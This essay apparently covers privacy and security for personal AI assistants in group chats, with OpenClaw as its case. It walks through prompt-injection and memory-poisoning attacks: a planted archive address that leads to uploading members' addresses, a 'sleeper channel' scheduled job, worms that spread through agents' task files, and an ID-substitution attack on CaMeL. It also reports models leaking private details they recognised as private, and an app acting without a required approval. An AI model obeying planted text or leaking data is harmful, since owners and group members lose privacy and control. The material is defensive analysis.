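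*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, describes the same problem in a company. A chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, which cover salary data, so it may post salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them. OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program use someone's accounts, assumes that one person is giving the program some of their own permissions. According to South, no popular protocol supports an agent that works for several people with different permissions, and the agent has no standard way to find the permissions that everyone in the channel shares.

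### The intersection rule

If the assistant could find those shared permissions, it could limit each reply to data that everyone in its audience may read. Let *V* be the audience and *R*(*d*) the set of people who may read document *d*. The assistant may use *d* only if *V* ⊆ *R*(*d*). Equivalently, it lists the documents each person may read and keeps the intersection, the documents that appear on every list.

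Suppose Ana's laptop holds four documents, and three people might be in a conversation.

| Document | Ana may read it | Ben may read it | Leo may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The club's calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The members' addresses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leo's quote for printing the newsletter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana's bank statement | Yes | No | No |

When Ana is alone with the assistant, it may use all four documents. With Ana and Ben present, it may use the calendar and the addresses, and with Ana and Leo, the calendar and the quote. With all three present, it may use only the calendar, although each of them may read at least two of the documents. Who asks makes no difference, so in the group Ana gets the same answer as Leo.

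The rule has to cover what the model reads as well as what it repeats. Suppose the assistant has read Ana's bank statement, and the club asks whether she could lend it $300 until the subscriptions come in. Answering "probably not this month" suggests she is short of money, even though it quotes no figures. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) therefore applies the rule before the software calls the model. Each fact in the assistant's memory carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The software adds the fact to the model's input only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. If it can't establish who is present, it uses only facts marked as public.

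Liu tested the design on 79 invented scenarios, and no forbidden fact reached the model's input. As Liu acknowledges, this result follows from the rule itself, so the test is evidence only that the code follows the rule. It doesn't measure how useful the assistant remains, and it assumes that the messaging platform correctly reports who is in the conversation.

A refusal can itself reveal private information. For example, "Only Ana can see that file" confirms that the file exists and identifies whom to ask. Fan and colleagues instruct their model not to name other users or speculate about why access is restricted. In Liu's system, a lookup in one of the memory stores returns the same "not found" whether the item is missing or restricted.

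### What the rule costs

Suppose a thirteenth person joins the club on Monday. Under Liu's rule, the newcomer is outside the audience for everything the assistant recorded while the club had twelve members. The assistant can no longer use any of that information in the group unless somebody has marked it public. This includes the meeting date it announced on Sunday. If a member had left instead, the assistant could still use everything it could use before.

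A similar loss occurs when people learn the same fact separately. If Ana tells Ben about the hall booking in one conversation and Leo in another, the assistant stores two records, and neither lists all three people. It can't mention the booking when all three are together, even though they all know about it. Liu accepts this overblocking because merging the records would require software to judge whether both mean the same thing, and a wrong judgement could leak private information.

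The rule also checks the audience only at the moment of the reply, while the chat may keep the reply for years. On Slack, someone who joins a public channel can normally scroll back through its history, so a cautious assistant would have to assume that anyone in the company might eventually read its answer there. On any platform, a member can also copy a reply and send it elsewhere.

In a large group, the rule may leave the assistant very little to answer with. If each of the eleven members besides Ana could read 90% of her documents, and their permissions were independent, only about 31% of the documents (0.9¹¹) would be readable by all eleven. That share would be higher in a team whose members have similar jobs, and lower in Ana's club, where nobody else has permission to read anything on her laptop. Her operating system records that she may open her files, but not whether Ben may know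 what is in them.

Someone therefore has to decide in advance who may read what. Ana can do this once by giving the club's assistant a folder and a calendar that contain only what every member may see. She would be working out the intersection by hand, which needs no new software. The assistant would still not answer Ben's question about Carla's address in the group. It could answer him privately, where the audience is smaller, but only with a tool that sends messages outside the room, which Ana had good reason to remove.

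### Contextual integrity

A rule based only on who has already been told something sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose Ana told her assistant in private that she is allergic to nuts. When the club plans a dinner and asks about allergies, she would want the assistant to mention hers, but the rule forbids it. Suppose also that Carla told the whole club about her operation. When the same twelve people are choosing a treasurer, the rule lets the assistant bring up her health, which most of them would find appalling.

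Both cases fall under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists what those norms depend on: the type of information, who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. Carla's news reached the club on the understanding that friends might help. Raising it in a discussion of who should be treasurer breaks those terms, even though the recipients are the same. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to an assistant's memory. In its example, health information from a request for advice later appears in an email to a colleague.

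The theory describes what people expect of one another better than the intersection rule does, but it is much harder to enforce. It depends on whether Carla would mind, which a program can't look up the way it can check whether Leo is on a list.

Software might learn people's preferences instead. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Each person's answers depended on the context but were fairly consistent within it, and often resembled other people's. A system trained on the answers predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. That could spare Ana many questions, but without the confidence limit the system would still be wrong about once in every seven decisions. The study also concerned sharing data with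 software tools, not with acquaintances in a group chat.

### How often models tell the group too much

Most tests of whether models respect such norms have involved a single recipient. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests groups, using 562 invented workplace conversations, each set in a team of 20, in which an assistant speaks for one employee. The assistant's memory contains something sensitive about that employee, such as a health condition or their immigration status, mixed with preferences and practical constraints. Each conversation ends with a reasonable question from a colleague, for instance about scheduling. A good answer would say that the employee can't take on extra shifts but leave out the illness that prevents it.

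A second model judged whether each answer revealed the sensitive detail and whether it used anything helpful from the memory. The first experiment compared group replies with one-to-one replies, which only the questioner would see. In both, the researchers told the assistant who should not learn the sensitive detail. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of one-to-one replies and 27% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Five small open-weight models leaked it in 41% to 64% of one-to-one replies and 57% to 70% of group replies, though Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five, leaked it slightly less often in groups.

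The instructions differed slightly between the two settings. In the one-to-one version, they told the assistant to avoid the subject with its current recipient. In the group version, they told it which participants should not know, and it had to work out that those participants would read its reply. This extra step makes the comparison a little unfair to the group setting, but a real assistant has to take it too.

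In a second experiment, the researchers gave no preferences and tested several sets of privacy instructions. The table shows the share of group replies that leaked the sensitive detail and the share that were useful.

| Instructions | GPT-5.5 leaked | GPT-5.5 was useful | Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked | Gemini 2.5 Pro was useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about privacy | 49% | 82% | 39% | 75% |
| Mild privacy prompt | 26% | 80% | 27% | 74% |
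| Strict privacy prompt | 9% | 66% | 9% | 66% |
| Step-by-step privacy check | 13% | 72% | 18% | 74% |

The 49% in the first row may overstate the problem. The employee had stated no preference, so Ruzzetti and colleagues counted every disclosure as a leak, though real people might not have minded some of them. The mild prompt seems like a good tradeoff for GPT-5.5, since it nearly halved the leaks and barely reduced usefulness. The strict prompt reduced leaks much further but made roughly one in five useful answers useless.

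To find the cause, the researchers also took 200 of the conversations and separately asked the models who was present, who already knew the secret, whether a particular person should hear it, and whether the whole group should. The small Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The two strongest models leaked mostly in conversations where they either misjudged what the group should hear or answered all four questions correctly. In the second case, the model could apparently tell that the detail was private but included it anyway.

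A model wrote all the conversations in English and set them at work, where norms are clearer than in a club. Newer models probably leak less. But the experiment involved no attacker or pressure, unlike *Agents of Chaos*, where people coaxed assistants into handing over their owners' mail.

Giving the model less to read may work better than telling it to be discreet. *HEAMS* (2026) compared ways of supplying an assistant with memories on 729 tasks, though these did not specifically involve groups. When the model had all the memories in its input, it disclosed something it shouldn't have in 69% of tasks and gave a helpful answer without any leak in 29%. With a memory system that recalled only what the task needed, those figures were 32% and 46%. Without any memory, the model leaked in 3% of tasks but was helpful in only about a third.

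### How private text reaches a room in OpenClaw

Ana's privacy therefore depends largely on which of her private messages can reach the model when it answers the club. The club has its own session, so its history doesn't include her private chat, but OpenClaw has several other ways to pass information between the two.

**Shared private chats.** If Ana approves Ben for private messages, OpenClaw puts his messages in the same main session as hers by default. Its documentation once gave an example of the danger, in which Alice tells the assistant about a medical appointment and Bob then asks, "What were we talking about?" OpenClaw warned that the model might answer him from Alice's conversation, so Bob could learn about her appointment even if he asked only because he had forgotten what he'd been discussing.

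The "dmScope" setting prevents this. OpenClaw recommends the value "per-channel-peer", which gives each sender a separate session on each platform. Another value gives each sender one session across all platforms, and a third separates sessions by sender, platform and the owner's account on that platform. Ana can still continue on her laptop what she began on her phone if she links her own accounts so that they share a session. But a separate session only keeps her words out of Ben's history, and he could still ask the assistant to look for them.

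**Long-term memory.** OpenClaw keeps lasting facts in a file called MEMORY.md, which it adds to the model's input at the start of a session. In early 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory* restricted the file to the main private session, not groups. The current documentation no longer includes that restriction. *Memory overview* describes the file as loading at the start of a session, and OpenClaw elsewhere specifies "every fresh session". A second file, USER.md, also loads at the start and holds the owner's preferences, relationships and current projects.

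An owner should therefore assume that both files may be in the club's session until she has checked. Ana can check with a command that lists what OpenClaw has put into a conversation's context. The files' contents may surprise her, because she may not have written any of them. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it has the model save important points to daily notes, and a background process later moves some of these into MEMORY.md. Something she mentioned once about Carla's health could end up there. A separate agent for the club would avoid this problem because it would have its own memory files.

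OpenClaw is more careful with a newer feature, which lets the assistant on a personal installation automatically recall relevant passages from the owner's other private conversations. By default, the feature doesn't carry passages between private chats and groups such as the club's, in either direction. OpenClaw also turns the feature off when the owner separates private senders, unless she explicitly turns it back on.

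**Tools that read other sessions.** An assistant in the club can still look through Ana's private chat on purpose if it has the session tools. According to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, these can list conversations, search their text, read their history and send messages into them. A visibility setting determines which conversations they can access. The table shows how this setting affects an assistant answering the club outside a sandbox.

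| Visibility setting | Sessions the assistant can read from the club's room |
|---|---|
| "self" | The club's own |
| "tree" | The club's own and any that it has started |
| "agent" | All of the same agent's, including Ana's private chat |
| "all" | Those of every agent on the gateway |

According to OpenClaw, the default in September 2026 was "all", and access between agents was also on. The default was the same in late November.

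The default for the session tools used to be narrower. OSV lists an earlier advisory warning that these tools could expose one person's transcripts to another when several people shared an agent, and in version 2026.2.25 OpenClaw listed "tree" as the default. The project has since widened the default and now closes reports that treat the wider setting as a flaw by itself. This is consistent with its position that everyone on a gateway should trust one another, and it is convenient for an owner with several agents and no guests. But the change is worse for anyone who has added a personal assistant to a group and relies on the defaults.

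When people with different levels of trust share a gateway, OpenClaw suggests "agent" or "self", and it lets owners turn off access between agents or limit it to particular pairs. The "agent" setting would not help Ana, because one agent serves both her and the club. "Tree" would suit her better because it makes an exception for the main session, which can read all of the agent's other sessions. She could ask in private what the club had decided, but the club could not ask about her. If Ben's private messages also go into the main session, however, he can read the same sessions, and she would need "self" or a separate session for him. Running the club's tools in a sandbox also limits them to the club's own sessions by default.

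Two other protections provide only limited help. The history tool removes text that looks like a password or access key, but it would leave in a sentence about Ana's divorce. When several people have steered a run, OpenClaw also requires the model to name one of them, and uses that person's authority to decide which sessions the tools may open. This check covers only who is asking, so if the call names Ana, the tools may open her private chat even though the answer goes to the whole club.

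For a conversation that must stay out of reach, Ana can start an incognito thread, which the session tools can never access. She can start one only in OpenClaw's web interface, not from WhatsApp, and it disappears within 24 hours.

**Messages sent across conversations.** Private details can also reach the club when nobody there has asked anything. Ana writes in her private chat, "Tell the club I can't come on Thursday." Earlier that day, in the same session, she had asked the assistant to add a hospital appointment to her calendar. The model tells the club that she will be at the hospital. Ana was allowed to make the request and the tool was allowed to send the message, but the model used details from a chat that only Ana reads in a message to twelve people.

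Ana could limit the message tool to the current conversation, but she would then have to write to the club herself. If she lets the assistant write to other conversations, it should show her the exact words before it sends them. For a message this short, writing it herself would be about as quick as checking the assistant's draft.

Two agents on one gateway can exchange information in a similar way. An owner can let the club's agent send questions to her private agent without letting it read that agent's history. The club's agent could then ask whether Ana is free on Thursday and pass on a simple "no". But OpenClaw warns that the agent receiving the question can still disclose data in its answer, so the private agent would need to reliably answer "no" without giving the reason.

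**Verbose output.** If Ana turned on tool summaries in the group to find out why a search had failed, the summaries could show members file names or search terms that the answer would have left out. Displaying the model's reasoning is riskier, because it may well include an illness that the model rightly leaves out of its reply.

### What other products leave out of groups

When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, the assistant neither used members' personal memories in a group nor created new ones from the conversation. This prevents one member's private history from reaching the others through memory, even if new people join later or the model misjudges what to share. It also means ChatGPT can't recommend a restaurant that suits everyone unless they all state their preferences again.

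Because Anthropic's Claude Tag uses its own service accounts in Slack channels, the finance chief could ask a question there without giving it access to any salary data. But an administrator still has to choose accounts whose contents everyone in the channel is allowed to read. If the administrator connects the payroll system to a channel where even one member shouldn't see payroll data, Claude can post the salaries South was worried about.

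By default, Claude Tag stays off in channels with outside guests. This is a crude form of the intersection rule, since a single guest makes the assistant unavailable to the whole channel. The default is easy to understand and enforce, but it would frustrate a team that invited the guest to work with them.

Consumer agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are built around one person's connected accounts, which is what made the finance chief's agent dangerous in a channel. Muse asks before it sends an email, and a similar preview would help with a group reply if the owner thinks about who will read it. Otherwise, Ana might well approve a message containing Carla's address because Ben asked politely and the address is correct.

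## Delayed effects of group content and checks before a tool runs

Text can also travel the other way, from the club's group into Ana's private chat. Suppose Ana has followed most of the advice for careful owners, so only she and Ben can wake the assistant in the group, and it has no shell there. The same agent still serves both chats and can save notes.

Leo writes in the group that the club's photo archive has moved and gives a new web address. Ben quotes the message and asks the assistant to remember it, so the assistant saves a note. Three weeks later, Ana asks the assistant in her private chat to copy the club's folder to the archive. The assistant finds the note and uploads the folder, including the members' address list, to a server that Leo controls.

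None of Ana's restrictions prevented this. The group's tool policy applied on the evening Leo wrote, when the assistant had nothing dangerous to do. By the time of the upload, Ana was asking in a private chat, where she has every tool. Leo only had to supply a false fact because the instruction came from Ana, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably miss his message.

The note might have appeared without Ben's request, because OpenClaw also saves points from long conversations to memory automatically. The club's text could get there in this way if the club's session can write to the agent's workspace. Text from a group can also wait in other places:

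| Where the group's text waits | What brings it back | How an owner can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A note in the agent's memory | A new private session, or a search of the memory | Give the group its own agent, with its own memory |
| A file that both sessions can open | A question from the owner about the file | Share folders with the group read-only |
| An add-on that the agent wrote | A task for which the agent uses the add-on | Stop the group's sandbox from writing to the agent's workspace |
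| A scheduled job | The clock, perhaps with nobody present | Deny the group the scheduling tool, and check the details of every new job |

### Sleeper channels

Two papers from May 2026 study such delays. Maloyan and Namiot use the term "sleeper channel" for the pattern in which untrusted text arrives, is stored, and takes effect later without further action by the attacker. They classify cases by where the text is stored and by how far the effect is from the text's arrival. The effect might come in a later session, on another platform, through a message to one of the owner's contacts, or in a program other than the agent.

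Their main example uses OpenClaw's scheduler, which they traced through the source code as it stood on April 27. An outsider emails the owner a tip about a daily "health check" that includes a web address. The assistant saves a summary of the email to its memory. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health check from that email, and it creates a scheduled job that reports to the outsider's address. OpenClaw reserves the scheduling tool for the owner, but the check passes because the owner made the request. The assistant is again a confused deputy, this time triggered by the owner. The owner can see that the assistant is creating a job but can't tell that the address came from a stranger.

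To test whether a model would go along with the attack, Maloyan and Namiot gave it the owner's request and the saved note. They wrapped the note in the markers that OpenClaw puts around outside text and included OpenClaw's usual security warning. The model produced a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials and nothing usable in the other. A two-stage version had bad outcomes in 7 of 10 trials.

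This was a small test of one unnamed model, and the owner had asked it to do what the email described, so a human secretary might well have done the same. The result is good evidence that a warning label helps little when the owner has asked the assistant to use the labelled text. It is much weaker evidence of how often a whole attack would work, from the email to the running job. The paper leaves that to a larger study, with at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defence.

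In the example that starts in a group chat, a member gets the agent to write an add-on that the owner's private session later loads. This example depends on more assumptions, including that the owner has given the group's sandbox write access to the agent's workspace, which is not the default.

### Text that spreads between agents

Zha and Wang study what happens when the saved text also makes the agent send messages. Many agents take a scheduled turn, often called a heartbeat, in which they read a file of pending tasks and decide whether to do anything. If text from a group gets into that file, the agent reads it as part of its own to-do list. The agent may then post the text in a shared channel, where another agent reads it, saves it and repeats the process. Text that spreads this way is a worm, meaning a program or text that copies itself from one machine to the next.

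They tested three open-source frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. By analyzing the source code, they found 31 files and similar stores that an agent could write to and whose contents later returned to the model's input. The contents of 26 returned as part of the user's turn, and those of the other 5 in the system prompt. Without further human action, text from a single message spread through a chain of three agents in each framework and through another chain that crossed from one framework to another.

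Most of these results are ticks in a table, without the number of attempts. Zha and Wang report rates for only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both complied 100% of the time, but they were small models and already old in May. Zha and Wang also report that models followed the text more often when it returned in the user's turn, but give no figures. The experiments establish that the route exists in real software, but they are a poor guide to how often a late-2026 model would comply.

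In one framework, the permission setting that turned off messaging stopped the text from spreading but let it persist, and the one that turned off file writing did the opposite. Only the minimal settings stopped both, and they also prevented the agent's normal work. Zha and Wang conclude that permissions are not enough, because they allow or block legitimate and planted notes alike. This is right for Ana's private assistant, which needs to write files and send messages. It is less of a problem for an assistant that only answers the club's questions, which can post its replies without either tool.

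### The low-water-mark rule

Both papers' defences work much like the low-water-mark policy that Kenneth Biba described in the 1970s to keep unreliable data from corrupting important files. Under that policy, a program's trust level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and the program can then change only things at that level or below. For an assistant, this means a turn gets no more authority than its least trusted source allows.

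Let *C* be the set of sources in the model's input and *ℓ*(*s*) the trust level of source *s*. The level of the turn is

*L* = min { *ℓ*(*s*) : *s* ∈ *C* }

and the gateway permits an action only if the action requires a level of *L* or lower. Suppose Ana has level 2, members she knows have level 1, and strangers and web pages have level 0. The shell requires level 2, the club's calendar level 1, and a plain answer level 0. If Ana asks for something in a fresh private session, *L* is 2 and she has the shell. If the assistant then reads the note about the archive, which came from Leo, *L* falls to 0. The assistant can tell her what the note says but can't upload anything.

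Ana's request therefore no longer gives Leo's text her authority. She can still have the folder uploaded by starting a session without the note and typing an address she has checked, or by approving that one upload if the software allows it.

Because the level only ever falls, a strict version of the rule takes away the shell for the rest of the session if Ana's assistant reads one web page in the morning. In the club's group, Leo's messages may be in the history from the first day. The software therefore needs a safe way to start again. In Zha and Wang's design, the agent regains its powers after its context is reset or a check outside the model approves the text. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that clears the context after every request and brings back only the entries that the next request needs.

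### How labels work and how summaries lose them

To apply the rule, the software must know where each piece of text came from, even weeks later. Maloyan and Namiot attach a provenance label to everything the model can read. The label names the platform, the person and the device, and ordinary code writes it when the text arrives. Anything the model produces inherits the labels of everything it has read. If an item *f* draws on inputs *b₁* to *bₙ*, then

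labels(*f*) = labels(*b₁*) ∪ … ∪ labels(*bₙ*)

An action with lasting or outside effects can go ahead only if every label on the text that led to it is on the owner's trusted list, or if the owner has approved that exact action. Text with no label counts as untrusted. The model's tool calls inherit labels too, so an address from Leo keeps his label even after the model rewords the sentence around it.

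OpenClaw's markers around outside text look similar but do much less. According to Maloyan and Namiot, in the April version only the model uses them, and no code checks them before a tool runs. The markers may also be lost when the model summarises the text. For example, the model reads Leo's marked message and writes "The club's photo archive is at this address", with no markers and no author. When Ana's private session loads that sentence three weeks later, it looks like the assistant's own knowledge.

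Summarising doesn't reliably remove harmful content either. Zha and Wang used one model to write attack text, another to summarise and reword it as an agent would, and a third to judge how much of its effect survived. Text refined this way kept more of its effect than ordinary attack text, though they don't publish the rates. OpenClaw suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. This helps because the reading agent can't act on what it reads, but an attack may survive in the summary, which the main agent can act on. The summary should therefore keep the label of its source.

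SEAgent avoids the problem by storing past requests and tool results unchanged, each with a record of its origin. It uses a model only to select the relevant entries, so each entry still has that record when it is retrieved.

Zha and Wang instead restrict what can become trusted memory. The model may write freely to a store of candidates, but the agent doesn't load this store automatically. Ordinary code promotes a candidate only if it fits a fixed form, comes from a permitted source, and stays within limits on its scope, authority and lifetime. Free-form instructions and rules about where to send data don't qualify. A meeting date might qualify but could still be false, because fitting the form doesn't make it correct.

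Typed memory is one of four parts of Zha and Wang's defence. The software also blocks changes to the files that define the agent's identity and rules. It refuses to show the model a file containing untrusted text while the agent has risky tools. If the agent has to read something from outside, such as an email, it loses those tools or needs approval to use them. In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence stopped every attack they had demonstrated. They say that normal work continued, but give no figures for wrongly blocked tasks or delays.

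Each paper proves a theorem about its defence. Under Maloyan and Namiot's theorem, every action their gate permits either has only trusted sources or has the owner's fresh approval. The theorem depends on seven demanding conditions, including complete coverage of every read and write, and correct labels from the messaging adapters. A label is wrong whenever the adapter misidentifies the sender, and text that Ben pastes from Leo gets Ben's label even when the adapter works correctly.

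The proof is therefore most useful as a list of what a developer would have to get right. Maloyan and Namiot's published code covers five of the ten checkpoints in their design. It passes 42 tests, including one in which it refuses the health-check job. However, it uses stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw, and they had not deployed it. They left the burden on ordinary users, which could be heavy in a group, for their later study. Their list of actions that need trusted sources or approval includes sending messages. If that list is taken literally, Ana would have to approve every reply to the club once the assistant had read something by Leo.

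### Fixed rules for each tool call

A simpler check examines what the assistant is about to do, regardless of where the text came from. Zhao and colleagues built a two-layer version for OpenClaw and tested it against the attacks in *LivePI*. Before the model reads anything, ordinary code searches the input for six kinds of suspicious pattern, such as claims to be an administrator or text hidden in a web page. Then, before each tool call, fixed rules determine whether to allow it, send it to a person for review, or block it. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

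The rules depend on the details of a call as well as the name of the tool. They can allow a shell command that lists a folder, but not one that reads a private key. They also depend on what has already happened in the session. For instance, if the assistant has opened something sensitive, a later attempt to send a message or load a web page needs review.

With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to 0%. Zhao and colleagues also ran 123 ordinary tasks, in which the assistant made 899 tool calls. The defence sent 8 of these calls for review and blocked 1, interrupting about 1% of them.

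But Zhao and colleagues had added seven rules for the resources that the attacks targeted: cryptocurrency wallets, firewall settings, email, sensitive documents, credentials, sharing with outsiders, and system settings. They say that the defence is specific to their tests and that the result is not a general safety claim. An attacker with some other goal, such as posting an insult in Ana's name, might not trigger any of the rules.

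The 0% figure also counts any call sent to review as stopped. This assumes the reviewer would refuse it, but Ana might approve it, especially if it seemed to be part of something she had asked for.

The low rate of interruptions has a similar weakness, because the seven rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. The email rule can require review even for reading a mailbox, so an owner who wants an inbox summary every morning might get a prompt each time. The figures also don't measure whether the assistant did the tasks well.

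The rules are also limited in a group because the published example of the information they receive includes the tool, command, folder, cost and session state, but not the person who asked. Ana could therefore use them to protect her wallet from Leo only by accepting the same prompts when she uses it herself, which seems reasonable for payments.

### Mandatory access control

SEAgent (Ji et al., January 2026) combines fixed rules with a record of where information has travelled. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system applies its rules to every action and the programs it controls, including the model, can't change them.

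For each request, SEAgent draws a graph of the user, the agents, the tools and the databases involved, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Each tool has labels for how much harm it could do and whether its output is trustworthy, and agents and databases have labels too. Rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One rule blocks any path from an unverified database to a tool that could do more than minor harm. If Ana's assistant had used this rule and treated its memory as an unverified database, it would have refused to upload the club's folder.

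In AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents, 39.1% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against an earlier isolation system and none against SEAgent. When instructions were planted in databases that the agent consulted, the unprotected agent followed them in 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of harm, and SEAgent stopped them all.

SEAgent's effect on ordinary work depended on the test. When each task came as a single request, it wrongly stopped only two tasks, both because the researchers had labelled Wikipedia as unverified. In longer conversations, where it had to use its memory system, it made the right tool calls 68.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but it was larger in tasks that needed two tools, where SEAgent scored 50.0% and the unprotected agent 74.4%.

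SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let a harmful action through. The researchers didn't test attacks by one user on another, which they argue SEAgent prevents by keeping each user's history separate. That may be true when each user has a private conversation with the agent, but a club's members share one conversation, and the assistant is meant to follow all of it.

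### Who should approve a group's request

Some actions are too risky to allow automatically but not bad enough to forbid, so a person has to decide. When the request comes from a group, that person should be the owner of whatever the action would use. If Ben asks for something that uses Ana's laptop or accounts, Ana decides. Ben may explain why he needs it, but his request can't count as permission.

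If an OpenClaw owner has turned approvals on, who can answer them depends on the platform. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, only accounts on a list of approvers can approve or refuse on Discord and Telegram, and that list can come from the accounts Ana has registered as the owner's. On Slack, Matrix, Microsoft Teams and similar platforms, a typed reply in the same chat follows the ordinary rules for who may use commands there. If Ana has given Ben that right, he could apparently approve his own request. She should test this with a harmless command before relying on it.

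Developers of other assistants face the same choice. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chat bots, lets them name the approvers by user ID and advises doing so "for anything consequential". It also warns that if a developer sends button presses to their own web address, nothing verifies who pressed the button, and anyone who knows the address can send a false approval.

### Where the prompt should appear

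The prompt should go to Ana in private. In the group, everyone would see the command, which may contain file names or addresses, and other members could urge her to approve it quickly. By default, OpenClaw sends prompts to the approvers' private chats if it knows who the approvers are and the platform supports this. For certain sensitive commands that only the owner may use in a group, it sends both the prompt and the result privately, on another platform if necessary, and the group sees only a short acknowledgement.

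A private chat is still a weak place for approvals if the assistant can use it too. An assistant that controls Ana's logged-in browser might be able to open her messages and approve its own request. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require approvals to come from a separate device, over a connection the model cannot write to. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026) describes a less strict separation in its own product, NemoClaw. The owner chats with the agent on Telegram, but blocked network requests appear in a separate terminal program. This is safer than a button in the chat, but of little use to an owner who is out with only a phone.

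### What the prompt must show

Ji and colleagues describe an attack that a vague confirmation prompt would miss. The owner of a smart home asks the assistant to let her daughter in, using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker has added text to the message that substitutes another ID. The researchers tried this on CaMeL, a well-known defence that fixes the sequence of steps before the agent reads any outside text. The agent followed the correct steps but opened the door to the wrong person. Asking the owner "Grant access to the front door?" would not have prevented this, because she did want to grant access.

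Ana therefore needs to see the exact command or message, files, and recipient or address. A copy of *Exec approvals* from a spin-off of OpenClaw lists the command and its arguments, the folder, the agent, the full path of the program, and the machine and policy that apply. This is enough for an owner who has just made the request herself, but for a group the list also needs the name of the person who asked, the room, and the source of any important detail. In the archive example, the most useful line would be "This address came from Leo, in the club's group, three weeks ago", which the software can write only if the note has kept its label.

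Ordinary code should fill in these details from the tool call and the gateway's records. If the model writes the confirmation prompt, anyone who has influenced the model can also influence what the prompt says, as SafeBreach did with Gemini.

The approval must then apply only to what Ana saw. OpenClaw ties it to the exact command, arguments, folder and environment, and in some cases to the contents of the script that will run. If it can't identify which file a command would run, it blocks the command. A request expires after 30 minutes by default. Maloyan and Namiot go further and let each approval work only once, so that approving a payment can't authorise the same payment again an hour later.

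### Approvals that last

The "always allow" button also has a delayed effect. In OpenClaw, it adds the program to a stored list, which by default matches only the program, not its arguments. Suppose Ben asks for smaller photos, and Ana permanently allows the program that converts them. The same agent could later run that program on other files without asking her. For anything that began in a group, she should choose "allow once".

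Other products also make permissions easier to give than to take back. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 research systems they surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. When they tried Claude Cowork in May and June, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened.

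A setting may not do what its name suggests. For example, Claude's chat app created an email draft without asking, although that action was set to "Needs approval". None of the 21 systems came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct, and only GuardAgent covered the case of a malicious user among several users.

Approval prompts work only if the owner reads them. A person could carefully consider eight reviews in 899 calls, but if every reply in the group needed approval, Ana would learn to press "yes" without looking. She can keep the number down by having the software refuse outright anything the club doesn't need. She should also look through the agent's notes and scheduled jobs from time to time and delete any she doesn't recognise. When she wants to send the club's folder somewhere, she can ask the treasurer for the address and type it herself.
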